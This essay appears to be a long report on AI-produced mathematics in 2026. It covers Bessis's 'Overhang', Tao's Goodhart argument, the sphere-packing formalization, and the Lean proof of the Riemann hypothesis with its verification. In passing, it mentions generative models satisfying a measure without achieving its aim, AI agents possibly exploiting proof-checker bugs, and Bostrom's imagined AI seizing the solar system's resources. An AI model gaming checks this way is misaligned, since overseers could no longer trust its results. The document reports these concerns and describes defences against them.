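A model could settle an old problem without inventing anything, by noticing that an existing concept solves it. Suppose one mathematician states a problem, and another, in a different field, devises a concept for another purpose that happens to solve it, but nobody knows about both. Years later a third person notices, writes it up and gets the credit. Bessis calls the stock of such unnoticed solutions the Overhang, and he expects it to be gigantic. Language models can train on the whole literature, while a mathematician typically reads only a few hundred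 of its millions of papers in a career.

Bessis ran into the Overhang himself. The definition he is proudest of, which let him settle a famous conjecture, seemed to him a stroke of genius. He then discovered that it was essentially equivalent to a construction by Bökstedt, Hsiang and Madsen in algebraic K-theory, an entirely different area. He thinks a good language model might have spotted the resemblance while he was still unsure where his work was going, and finished before he did.

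Many of the AI results draw on existing ideas. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture, for example, used number systems from old work by Golod and Shafarevich. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* sorts the advances into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques that experts hadn't known or hadn't thought to try.

When a person makes such a connection, they usually replenish the stock of concepts and open problems with new ones. Bessis fears that people will be left with the slow work of keeping that stock in order while AI systems find every solution first.

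### Five stages, of which one was rewarded

Terence Tao reached a similar conclusion from a different direction in a public lecture at the July congress in Philadelphia. In the written version, *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), he asks readers to set aside the argument about how good the models are, assume that they will soon do a reasonable fraction of research tasks at a reasonable cost, and consider what mathematicians would then want.

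The possible goals he lists for mathematicians are solving open problems, developing theories, understanding the world, building a community, training their successors and making things of lasting beauty. He knows of no official list, and for a long time nobody needed one. Progress on any of these goals usually brought progress on the others, so mathematicians could track one and trust that the rest were advancing. For example, someone working on a hard problem would develop a technique, a community would form around it, students would learn it, somebody would write a textbook, and the theory would turn out to be useful elsewhere.

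Tao cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. The economist Charles Goodhart first noticed this in monetary policy, and Tao expects AI to make solving famous problems a less reliable sign of new ideas, for a technical reason and a commercial one. Generative models optimise for the appearance of a satisfactory answer, which makes them unusually good at finding ways to satisfy a measure without achieving what it is meant to measure. AI companies also profit from achievements that are easy to announce, and few results in mathematics are easier to announce than the solution to a famous problem.

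Tao then works out what mathematicians want from problem-solving in particular. He proposes a goal, considers what would go wrong if people pursued it too literally, and amends it. This leads him to five stages: proof generation, verification, exposition, publication and canonicalization. He observes that only proof generation was ever an explicit goal.

The goal of solving as many open problems as possible fails because it rewards wrong solutions. Mathematicians with public email addresses already receive a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. Solutions therefore need checking, and Lean can do much of that. But a proof can be checked without anyone understanding it. By the summer, the Erdős problems website had dozens of AI-generated submissions, many of them probably correct. For a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to vouch for the proof, and some submitters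 said they weren't qualified to.

So somebody has to explain the proof, but Tao points out that an explanation can be too smooth. When people write up their own proofs, the places they found difficult tend to show, in an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma, or a paragraph that has clearly been rewritten several times. Readers can then see where to slow down. AI polishing can make the routine steps and the hard ones look equally easy, which makes a proof pleasant to read but difficult to learn from. Tao gives the example of a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered with frustrated notes when he was young. By struggling through such papers he came to understand how Bourgain thought, and eventually he sought them out.

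Even a clear proof doesn't help its field until other mathematicians accept it and start using it. Referees and editors do much of the work of getting it accepted, unpaid and mostly without credit, and authors can't speed this up much. Canonicalization is even slower. In this stage, a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof", takes its most natural general form and enters the textbooks. Tao considers it the most valuable stage and the one that AI is least able to speed up. He also points out that AI models were trained on mathematics that earlier generations had canonicalized.

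Journals, prizes, priority and hiring all developed when proofs were scarce. Tao predicted that once proofs became abundant, they would pile up faster than people could check them, explain them, referee them or work them into books. OpenAI's October release suggests how large the backlog could get. At the three-hour average that Leech and colleagues reported, its 372 results represent about 47 days of continuous computing for a single user. Moshkovitz and other specialists needed weeks to work through the Unique Games proof alone. If each result took one specialist four weeks, all 372 would take nearly 29 years. Four weeks is a guess and surely too long for many of them, but even at two days each the total is about three working years.

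Tao's remedy is for mathematicians to put less emphasis on generating proofs, and in particular on being first, and more on exposition, refereeing, publication and canonicalization. He would also keep a result out of print if its authors couldn't give a clear talk on it. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes a blunter version from Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT. They imagine a city that uses gold as money and is suddenly visited by strangers with a philosopher's stone. Once gold is no longer scarce, fighting over it is pointless, and eventually it can't serve as currency at all. They think that recognition should now go to the exposition, teaching and synthesis that used to earn none. (Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, and notes that his views are older than that.)

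Bessis's argument assumes that AI proofs come without usable concepts. Tao's is harder to rebut because it assumes only that they arrive faster than people can absorb them. Referees would still be overwhelmed even if every AI proof were elegant and full of new ideas.

### The sphere-packing formalization

Both men's arguments imply that nobody will do the work that comes afterwards if the reward goes to whoever finishes first. The formalization of Maryna Viazovska's sphere-packing theorems looked like an early example.

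Viazovska won a Fields Medal in 2022 for work on how densely equal spheres can fill space. Hales had settled the question in three dimensions. Viazovska settled it in eight, where the best arrangement is a very symmetric one, the E₈ lattice, and then, with colleagues, in 24. Nobody doubted her proofs, so a formalized version would add almost nothing to anyone's confidence. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) writes that such a version would on its own be "close to worthless". Jeremy Avigad directs a new American institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics and saw much of what followed at first hand.

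In early 2024 Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student in Lausanne, started formalizing the eight-dimensional proof with Viazovska. He and his collaborators wrote a blueprint, an ordinary-language plan that breaks the proof into small pieces, and opened the project to volunteers in the summer of 2025. They wanted to understand the proof better and to build definitions and tools that later projects could use. They welcomed AI, and when companies sent in machine-written code, the team revised it to their own standard before accepting it.

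The company Math Inc. contributed in November 2025 and then went quiet. A few weeks before Avigad wrote his essay in March 2026, Hariharan came to his office looking pale. Hariharan had just learned that the company had secretly used Gauss, its proving agent, to finish the whole formalization. Gauss later formalized the 24-dimensional theorem as well, without further input from the team. A colleague of theirs called it a "drive-by proving".

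The company's proof ran to 200,000 lines, which disappointed people because of how mathematicians use Mathlib. They build on the library's definitions, so they need these to be general and to fit together. Someone in a hurry can define just the functions that one theorem requires and push through the calculations by brute force. Lean will accept this, but the next person who needs a slightly different function has to start again. Rewriting such code in a reusable form is extremely difficult and slow, according to Alex Kontorovich, and it sometimes changes the definitions and even the statement of the theorem.

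Bessis thought nobody would do that rewriting, because Math Inc. had already taken the credit for being first to formalize a theorem of that importance, which was the only reward. He quotes Patrick Massot, an expert in formalized mathematics, who said that AI companies would turn the area into a "giant radioactive wasteland" and advised young people to choose less shiny projects.

Avigad feared the same loss of incentive but was more hopeful. He reported that Math Inc. had worked with the team to give its members proper credit, and had promised to help them clean up the code in the open. The community was "cautiously optimistic". Bessis, writing seven weeks later, still called the code an orphan. Massot's forecast may prove wrong and Math Inc. may not keep its promise, so this episode mainly shows that a company can remove a research team's main external reward overnight. It doesn't show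 whether AI can do without concepts, since Viazovska had already supplied them.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a harder test of Bessis's prediction, which has done badly so far. Alpöge and Claude produced 17 million lines of Lean, the kind of work he expected to lie untouched. According to McBurnett, within ten days a group at Anthropic had cut it to about 300,000 lines and added a reading guide, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published a 265-page exposition, and Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had produced a shorter account that lists the steps it takes on trust. AI systems did much of the drafting. People will evidently simplify and explain a machine's proof when the theorem is the most famous one in the subject and Anthropic has an interest in seeing it understood. Explaining the hundreds of lesser results from October would bring much less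 glory.

### How Thurston emptied a field

A field can suffer in this way without AI. In the same 1994 essay, Thurston described how he had done this to foliations, the first subject he worked on. A foliation fills a space with thin layers, like the sheets in a ream of paper, except that the layers may bend and wind around. As a young man in the 1970s, he proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, including one that settles which spaces have them. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the subject. Mathematicians advised students not to enter it because Thurston was cleaning it out, and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it.

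He didn't think he had exhausted the subject, and plenty of approachable questions remained. He blamed the way he had published, in a formidable style for readers who already shared insights that few people had. He wrote that he "had the conception that what people wanted was to know the answers," but they wanted to understand the subject for themselves. They also needed some theorems left to prove, because mathematicians depend on credit for proving theorems.

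Thurston changed his approach when he later worked on three-dimensional spaces. He concentrated on explaining his ways of thinking and was slow to publish all the proofs he knew, so that others could earn credit by working things out. This is partly why his notes had the gaps that annoyed Jaffe and Quinn. A large and lively community formed around the work. Research on foliations also partly recovered, because David Gabai and others made important use of them in the 1980s.

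Thurston had many new ideas, and his theorems about foliations showed it. Mathematicians left the field because most of those ideas stayed in his head. When an AI solves a problem, there may be no person who has the ideas and could explain them. Thurston's remedy of holding results back also requires someone who wants to leave room for others. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Xiaolei Wu describes opening the group theory section of OpenAI's October release and seeing almost all the major open problems in his field. Another contributor, Henry Wilton, describes open problems as a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries. The problems gave the subject its structure and long-term goals, and one company had used up a great many of them in a day.

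Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes Gowers's worry that this could lead to a vastly larger literature with no community of experts who understand it. Almost all of mathematics would then resemble areas that survive only in old papers nobody reads. It is too soon to tell whether anything like this is happening to group theory, just as nobody could have detected it in Thurston's field after two months.

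### Objections

Many mathematicians don't recognise themselves in Bessis's code of honour. One reader commented beneath the essay that he was "a humble math professor trying to make an honest living as a teacher-scholar". In his experience colleagues care about what you bring to your particular community, though he allowed that this might be because he wasn't trying to prove age-old conjectures. He is probably right about most of the profession, since colleagues who talk every week don't need a famous theorem to judge each other's ability. Strangers do need that kind of evidence, and they sit on prize committees, run funding agencies and, like Kontorovich's dean, approve appointments without being able to read the papers. So the argument applies mostly to the top of the profession and to how outsiders judge it, where a famous theorem used to count for most.

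Understanding may also matter less than Bessis and Thurston say. *On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians*, an essay on the Weizmann Institute's website, points out that most mathematicians use many results in their research that they don't really understand. Since the October results, for example, a number theorist can stop worrying about Siegel zeros without having read the 199 pages that rule them out. Bessis accepts that proofs nobody understands may have considerable value, and he expects a second library of them, which he calls Mathslop, to grow alongside Mathlib. But a theorem's usefulness doesn't show that the person credited with it had new ideas.

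Some experts have found real creativity in AI solutions. Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems mix over time. He used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert took it further. In October, Sauer found the trick in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems that in his view "could not be farther apart". He told Proofs and Prompts that he was stunned, and he called the solutions "deeply creative".

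Mathematicians have always honoured people who notice connections between distant subjects. In the 1970s John McKay saw that 196,883, a number attached to a huge group of symmetries called the Monster, is one less than 196,884, which appears in a seemingly unrelated theory of functions. Richard Borcherds won a Fields Medal in 1998 for proving that the connection was real. Sauer's example could be filed under the Overhang, since the trick was already in print, but if a person had made Sauer's two connections, nobody would have called it mere retrieval. Other AI proofs have also produced something people could use. Moshkovitz found a new code in the Unique Games proof, and within three months of the unit distance result, mathematicians had used what they learned from it to refute the sum-product conjecture. So Bessis's claim that AI reaches theorems without leaving concepts is true of only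 some AI proofs.

Solving a famous problem was supposed to show that the solver had new ideas, but a person can now put forward a solution whose ideas came from a model. In his announcement, which Borretti (2026) quotes in *Re: Riemann*, Alpöge says that he steered the work towards combining two ideas he had seen together in a simpler setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Readers know how the work was divided only because he said so, as they couldn't have deduced it from the theorem or the 17 million lines of Lean. Nicholas Williams, another of the October contributors, was sad because he felt that an era was ending in which the ability to solve problems distinguished mathematicians from other people.

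Mathematicians might still be able to show their ability through work that AI can't do, such as inventing concepts. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, makes the most careful case for this. His best example is Galois. By 1824 Abel had shown that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree, but some particular ones can be solved with roots, and no list of examples could explain which. Galois attached to each equation a group, a new kind of object made up of certain rearrangements of the equation's solutions, and showed that the group's structure determines whether the equation can be solved this way. Gangloff argues that present AI systems search very well among the kinds of objects a problem already names but don't come up with new kinds, and that more computing won't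 change this.

Part of Gangloff's evidence is already out of date. He wrote in August that essentially every headline result from AI working on its own consisted of finding an example of something. In October OpenAI's model proved a bound on every zero of the zeta function, which is a general result rather than an example. His main claim still holds, because he distinguishes new categories of object from new members of existing ones. Moshkovitz's code is new and the quasi-Riemann proof contains a new sieve, but mathematicians have had codes and sieves for a long time. Gangloff calls his claim a bet and says he will lose it if a system proposes a new category of object that later proves fruitful. Bessis wouldn't take Gangloff's side of that bet for the long run. In April he rated the models' ability to put mathematics into its best form at barely above zero, but he saw nothing magical about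 the human brain and expected machines to surpass it eventually at this too.

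## The Riemann hypothesis: a checked proof that nobody yet understands

Bernhard Riemann published his conjecture about the zeta function in 1859, and by the twentieth century it was the problem mathematicians most wanted to solve. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof that he had found with Claude. Several independent computer programs have since checked every step. No person has read all of it, and Alpöge says he hasn't mastered some of the mathematics in it.

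### What Riemann conjectured

Primes become rarer at a predictable rate as numbers get larger. Roughly one number in fourteen is prime around one million, and one in twenty-one around one billion. Adding up these densities gives an estimate of how many primes lie below any given number. Below one million, the estimate is 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, an error of 130.

Riemann discovered that this error is a sum of waves, one for each zero of the zeta function, apart from the zeros at the negative even numbers, whose effect is negligible. A zero's real part determines how fast its wave grows with x. So the quasi-Riemann bound of 7/8 limits the error to about x^(7/8), and Riemann's conjecture that every real part is 1/2 limits it to about √x. Since the real parts are symmetric about 1/2, no other arrangement of the zeros could make the error smaller.

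Computers had already found more than ten trillion nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, all with real part 1/2, and hardly anyone doubted the conjecture. But numerical evidence about primes can mislead. The logarithmic integral, a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x, is too high at every x where anyone has computed the true count. Yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low at some larger x, and that it switches between too high and too low infinitely often.

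### Why mathematicians ranked it first

David Hilbert included the Riemann hypothesis in his 1900 list of problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. It has few practical uses, and Yates (2026) concedes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that a proof won't change many people's lives. Number theorists cared because so much of their work assumed it, including hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". The proof in November removed that condition from all of them.

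Even so, mathematicians mainly wanted the proof for the ideas they expected it to contain. Terence Tao said in a March 2026 interview that people prize such problems partly because they are fairly sure that a solution needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes the remark and describes what the problem had come to mean outside mathematics. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it.

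Few people expected a proof in 2026. Tao had recently speculated that one might come in 2050, with AI's help. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of the year.

### Seventeen million lines and no paper

Alpöge published a four-page note and an archive in fourteen parts. The Lean code is nearly 17.4 million lines long, according to the news agency IANS (2026). Someone reading a line every five seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need about twelve years to read it all.

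He didn't publish a paper. His note explained that Claude had written the argument out in more than 250,000 pages of prose, and that it would be wrong to post something so unreadable. Three days later he said that the number was a joke. He had never expected to get anything readable out of Claude, and he finds big numbers funny, so he had let it go on for as long as possible. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. On December 4 The Week still gave the larger figure beside Forshaw's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026), which reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award its prize.

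*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises Quanta's reporting that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts to reach the proof. Most of OpenAI's October results, by contrast, took a single prompt each. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist, told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

Alpöge can trace the central idea to earlier proofs of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where one counts the solutions of an equation in a finite number system, such as clock arithmetic with a prime number of hours. André Weil proved that version around 1940, and Sergei Stepanov later found a more elementary method. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that equals zero at every one of them. A polynomial of degree 1,100 has at most 1,100 zeros, so the equation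 has at most 1,100 solutions. That bound is usually too weak to help. But a polynomial can have several zeros at the same point, as x³ has three at 0. If it has ten at every solution, each solution accounts for ten of the 1,100 zeros, so there can be at most 110 solutions.

Mathematicians call the height of the stack the multiplicity, and they normally detect it by taking derivatives. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, which is one reason nobody had extended Stepanov's method to the primes. As a substitute, Claude proposed a chain of "theta lifts". Each lift turns one highly symmetric function into another and was meant to stand in for one more zero in the stack. Claude suggested using about √X lifts to count the primes up to X, or about a thousand when X is one million. Alpöge singled out this proposal as the one that would astonish his colleagues.

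So at least one person has an outline. But Alpöge says he has little mastery of the theory these chains belong to, and that parts of his summary paraphrase Claude's.

### What the computers checked

On November 12, eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London posted four questions to ask about any large Lean proof written by AI. Does the formal statement match the one people care about? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement, or only something that looks like it? And does it exploit a bug in Lean?

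Stating the hypothesis formally was the easiest part. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal version in Mathlib well before anyone had a proof, so there was no temptation to adjust it to fit one. It states that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. Experts in number theory and in Lean have carefully reviewed that definition.

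Dozens of people compiled the code. Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) shows that all 175,187 files had compiled at MIT without errors by the afternoon of the first day.

A bad definition of the kind Collas warned about could also be deliberate, and it would be easy to hide in 17 million lines. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a short file that contains only the statement of the hypothesis and depends only on Mathlib. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement exactly. Lean also lets an author assume any claim by declaring it an axiom. Michael Rubinstein scanned the source files for such assumptions and found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

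A bug in Lean itself would be harder to notice. Every Lean proof has to pass a small program called the kernel, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people found an unusual number of bugs in the kernel and other checkers during 2026 because AI models had become very good at looking for them. Some users worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics, although Breitner hasn't seen an agent do this unasked. The usual precaution is to run a proof through several independently written checkers. Breitner created another, called con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false argument, provided that the standard axioms of set theory are consistent. Con-leche and the other checkers all accepted Alpöge's proof.

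On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib maintainers certified the result. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" that the proof is correct and congratulates Alpöge.

None of this explains why the hypothesis is true or shows that any explanation in ordinary language is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in October that the Lean proof OpenAI released for the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't correspond to the written proof that came with it, according to Torres. Alpöge avoided that problem by publishing no written proof. But the people now writing explanations of his code can run into it, because Lean may accept the code even if an explanation describes a different argument or a wrong one.

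### The proof written by hand

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil published Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same result. Masullo had used no AI, and Landymore reports that he had worked on the problem for more than a decade. Vakil wrote his post, *Hurried Announcement* (2026), between meetings of the American Mathematical Society. He said that his Stanford colleague Brian Conrad had been examining the manuscript for months and that it looked good so far. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text, and to announce the proof only after enough people had read it.

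About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found in the draft using various AI models. Some ninety volunteers and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean, and McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that are false as printed. A careful author might be able to repair many of those. More seriously, the manuscript currently isn't a proof, because the whole argument depends on one step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis and therefore just as hard to prove. By November 25, Masullo was describing his manuscript as far from ready, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

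Masullo never chose to publish at that stage, and Conrad hadn't finished reading, so the episode is a poor test of ordinary refereeing. It still casts some doubt on the idea that readability is what makes a proof trustworthy. The readable argument looked sound to an excellent reader for months, but a crowd using AI models showed within days that it didn't work.

### Earlier proofs that were too much for their readers

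Very long proofs are not new, and some have become much shorter. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took about 500 pages to argue for a theorem about equations of the fifth degree. His argument had a gap, and most mathematicians ignored it. Abel proved the theorem in six pages in 1824.

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups hasn't shrunk in that way. Simple groups are the systems of symmetries that can't be broken down into smaller ones, much as a prime can't be factored, and the theorem lists every finite one: eighteen infinite families and 26 exceptions. The proof fills well over 10,000 journal pages by about a hundred authors. Specialists announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but one large case turned out to be unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed that gap only in 2004, with about 1,200 more pages. Mathematicians had used the theorem for about twenty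 years while its proof was incomplete, though somebody understood each piece of the proof.

Computers did part of the work on the four-colour theorem and on the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres, but people devised the plan in both cases. Appel and Haken reasoned that if some map needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. They drew up a list of nearly 2,000 patterns and showed that the smallest map had to contain one of them. The computer showed that any such map containing one of the patterns could be replaced by a smaller map that also needed five colours, so no smallest map could exist. Hales similarly reduced infinitely many ways of packing spheres to a few thousand arrangements and had a computer eliminate them. Bonsall could object that the computer hid part of the argument, but he knew that the hidden part was a very large number of similar cases.

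The Riemann hypothesis was known to be true before anyone other than Alpöge had seen even an outline of the proof, and he had learned parts of the outline second-hand. This, rather than the length of the Lean code, makes the proof different. Anthropic has also reported that Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, writing 13 million lines. Nobody concluded that Fermat's Last Theorem had become incomprehensible, because Wiles and many others could already explain why it holds.

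### Must a proof make sense to people?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, who work on the philosophy of mathematics, say that what Alpöge released doesn't deserve to be called a proof. They write that scientists usually have to take other people's word for a good deal of evidence, whereas a mathematician can, in principle, check a proof alone. That requires an argument that people can understand and pass on to one another. They grant that human proofs are full of gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes, and that mathematicians trust each other outside their own specialities. The usual defence of such proofs is that somebody could always turn them into complete formal ones. This defence treats the formal version as the ideal, and De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-written formalizations should lead mathematicians to reconsider that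 view.

Their definition excludes the original proofs of the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, because nobody could work through the computer's cases by hand. Yet mathematicians have called both results theorems for decades. The classification passes, because people wrote all 10,000 pages of its argument for others to read, even if no one could check them all in practice. The two computer proofs would also pass if the definition required only that people understand the plan and left routine cases to the machine. But Alpöge's code would then become a proof once somebody published a good enough outline of it, even if the code hadn't changed. Perhaps that is acceptable, since a community can come to possess an argument gradually. "Empty triumph" would then describe the situation in November, though, rather than being a lasting verdict on the result.

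Relying on other people's word also counts against their position in one respect. Someone who uses the classification of finite simple groups has to trust about a hundred authors, some of them dead. Someone who doubts the Riemann proof can download it and check it on a large enough computer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) provides scripts for this online. The doubter still has to trust the hardware and the proof checkers, but doesn't have to trust a colleague.

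The doubter learns from this that the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians have always wanted more than that, so De Toffoli and Duede have a stronger case here. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a set of guidelines that an interdisciplinary group drew up in June, says that people value proofs because they give the highest degree of certainty and impart understanding. Readers used to get both from the same text, so nobody had to decide which one "proof" referred to. It seems less confusing to call Alpöge's code a proof and add that it has so far supplied only the certainty.

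The Association for Human Mathematics, which wants research not to depend on AI models, objected on the day of the announcement. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) said that no human could reasonably claim to understand the code or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The doubt about correctness lasted about a day, but the point about responsibility has held up better. Alpöge put his name to the proof and has promised to explain it, but a colleague who asks him why a particular step works may get an answer that came from Claude. Readers who found a problem in Masullo's draft could at least take it to someone who had meant every line.

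Buzzard, who has spent years persuading mathematicians to use Lean, told The Register, in a comment McBurnett quotes, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Tao took a similar view on the day of the announcement, when he ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. A result about the Euler equations of fluid flow had a readable proof, and one about Navier–Stokes had a readable but incomplete proof. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

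Other mathematicians are more interested in what they might learn from the proof. The number theorists Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano discussed with Scientific American what its new ideas could make possible, and Scott Aaronson expects that distilling them will take years. Tao prized the problem because a proof would need new mathematics or a new connection, and Alpöge's account of Stepanov's method and the theta lifts suggests that this proof contains at least a new connection. That doesn't settle whether people can use the connection elsewhere. For the quasi-Riemann result in October, number theorists had an answer to that question within two weeks because they had a 199-page text to work from.

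### Bessis's scenario and what happened instead

In April David Bessis had imagined a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, presented to the public as a defeat for human beings. The real code was more than eight times as long, and Alpöge didn't present it as a defeat. In a personal and rather emotional note, he wrote of losing a guiding light he had followed since childhood, and then said he thought something much greater was beginning.

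Others framed the proof in the way Bessis had feared. Yates, a mathematician, thinks we will look back on it as the moment we realised that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest mental endeavour, and he compares it to a famous move by a machine at Go. He says that when a problem his whole generation grew up with is suddenly solved, it feels like waking to find that the mountain outside your bedroom window has gone.

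On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic also posted a version even shorter than the 300,000-line one. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original proof's length, and proves the same five theorems. Rubinstein checked it the next day, and six kernels accepted it in five hours. In a week the proof had shrunk from eight times the length Bessis imagined to a small fraction of that length.

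Explaining the proof is going more slowly. Rubinstein describes his 265-page guide as an aid to study and says it still has large gaps. It covers only the original hypothesis, not the generalised version, which concerns primes in regular sequences. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which limits a weighted sum over the primes and their powers. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, and proves none of them outright. Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote the guide with Rubinstein, so readers need to know exactly where it relies on the Lean code, and he states which facts he took from it. He has since added a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Adriazola's account runs to 73 pages, and Bartosz Naskręcki has built an interactive map that links each part of the argument to the corresponding lines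 of Lean.

Within ten days of the announcement, the company Axiom had extended the method to the zeta functions of families of other number systems, assuming three published theorems that it hadn't yet formalized. McBurnett lists this among the signs that the proof is becoming part of mathematics. The extension suggests that the method is useful beyond the Riemann hypothesis, but a company that works with AI can extend an argument without any of its staff understanding all of it.

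Alpöge expects much shorter arguments soon and thinks he may have made some strange choices in his own. In his view, the difficulty shows that mathematicians still lack the right concepts for the problem, and that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". If he is right, somebody still has to find the definitions that would make the proof short enough to teach.

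## Do mathematicians expect to be replaced?

Alpöge thinks his proof is hard to understand because mathematicians lack the right concepts. If he is right, mathematicians still have important work to do, unless AI finds those concepts first. They disagree about how likely that is and how much of their profession would be left if it happened.

### Tsimerman and Deng

At the congress in Philadelphia on July 23, 2026, a high-school reporter asked the new Fields medallists and other prizewinners what they would tell students who worried that AI would leave less room for them in mathematics. According to Understanding AI, Jacob Tsimerman, one of the medallists, encouraged students to keep learning and to engage with AI, but said of the profession, "I don't think it'll exist the way it exists right now." Yu Deng, another medallist, expected AI to help mathematicians instead of replacing them.

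Tsimerman has made a more precise forecast. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he says that AI will be better than mathematicians at doing mathematics within two years, or by about July 2028. In his lecture at the congress, he predicted that AI would also propose new conjectures and insightful definitions, according to Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). His main reason is the speed of recent progress. He has acted on his forecast. He no longer takes graduate students, because a conventional research project might prepare them for a career that won't exist, and he announced at the press conference that he was joining OpenAI's safety team.

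Deng imagines people coming up with theories, ideas and frameworks while AI works out some of the technical details. But as AI gets stronger, he said, "we'll redefine what are technical details".

The two men also seem to enjoy different things about the subject. Tsimerman loves being the first to solve a hard problem, and told Quanta that when you are close up "you just want to win". In May he wrote that many people enjoy mathematics mainly for the problem solving, and that many of them might not want to carry on without it. Deng expects the joy of studying mathematics to survive, which is compatible with all of Tsimerman's predictions about AI.

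### Reclassifying research as computation

Deng's movable boundary is an old idea. In his 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong*, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that many calculations that once counted as research now earn no more praise than adding ten-digit numbers. He wrote that mathematicians had stayed just ahead of the computers, "like action heroes outracing a fireball". If machines took over much of what people then called research, he expected mathematicians to reclassify it as computation and move on. Collas makes a related claim, that what machines now produce was always the residue of mathematicians' work, not its real product.

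Ellenberg's account fits the history of calculation well. But he made an exception for machines that surpass human mental powers altogether, and his account requires that mathematicians have other work to move to. The Riemann hypothesis is also much harder to reclassify than long multiplication, because mathematicians had ranked it first among their problems for generations.

After OpenAI's October release, Xiaolei Wu told Proofs and Prompts that other mathematicians were still claiming that the problems solved in their own fields "were actually not so important". He guessed that he had already passed that stage. In the same collection, Roman Sauer warned colleagues against this kind of defence, writing that their role will keep shrinking if they keep narrowing their subject to whatever they currently regard as human. He would rather expand the idea of what a mathematician does.

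In 2000 Timothy Gowers predicted an arrangement like Deng's, a golden age in which computers would do the boring parts of research, with "boring" covering more and more. He didn't expect it to last long, because he thought that some time in the following century computers would become good enough at proving theorems to transform pure mathematics completely. Michael Harris says in Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really* that Gowers has described a mathematics without mathematicians since 1999, and that Gowers considers it likely but isn't happy about it.

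Gowers's golden age may have begun and may already be ending. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) describes a team at Carnegie Mellon University that solved an open problem in April by combining code written by language models with formal verification. The team announced that the golden age had begun. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London used GPT-5.5 Pro to do in a day routine work that would previously have taken him weeks. He now feels like a conductor who no longer has to be the whole orchestra too. He expects many colleagues to refuse to work this way.

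### Is theory-building safe?

Sergiu Klainerman, who studies the equations of general relativity, calls Tsimerman's predictions irresponsible, particularly because they demoralise young mathematicians. He wrote his essay in October, after OpenAI's release, and accepts that many of its proofs are correct. He argues that Tsimerman's predictions rest on a mistaken belief that the main purpose of mathematics is to prove theorems.

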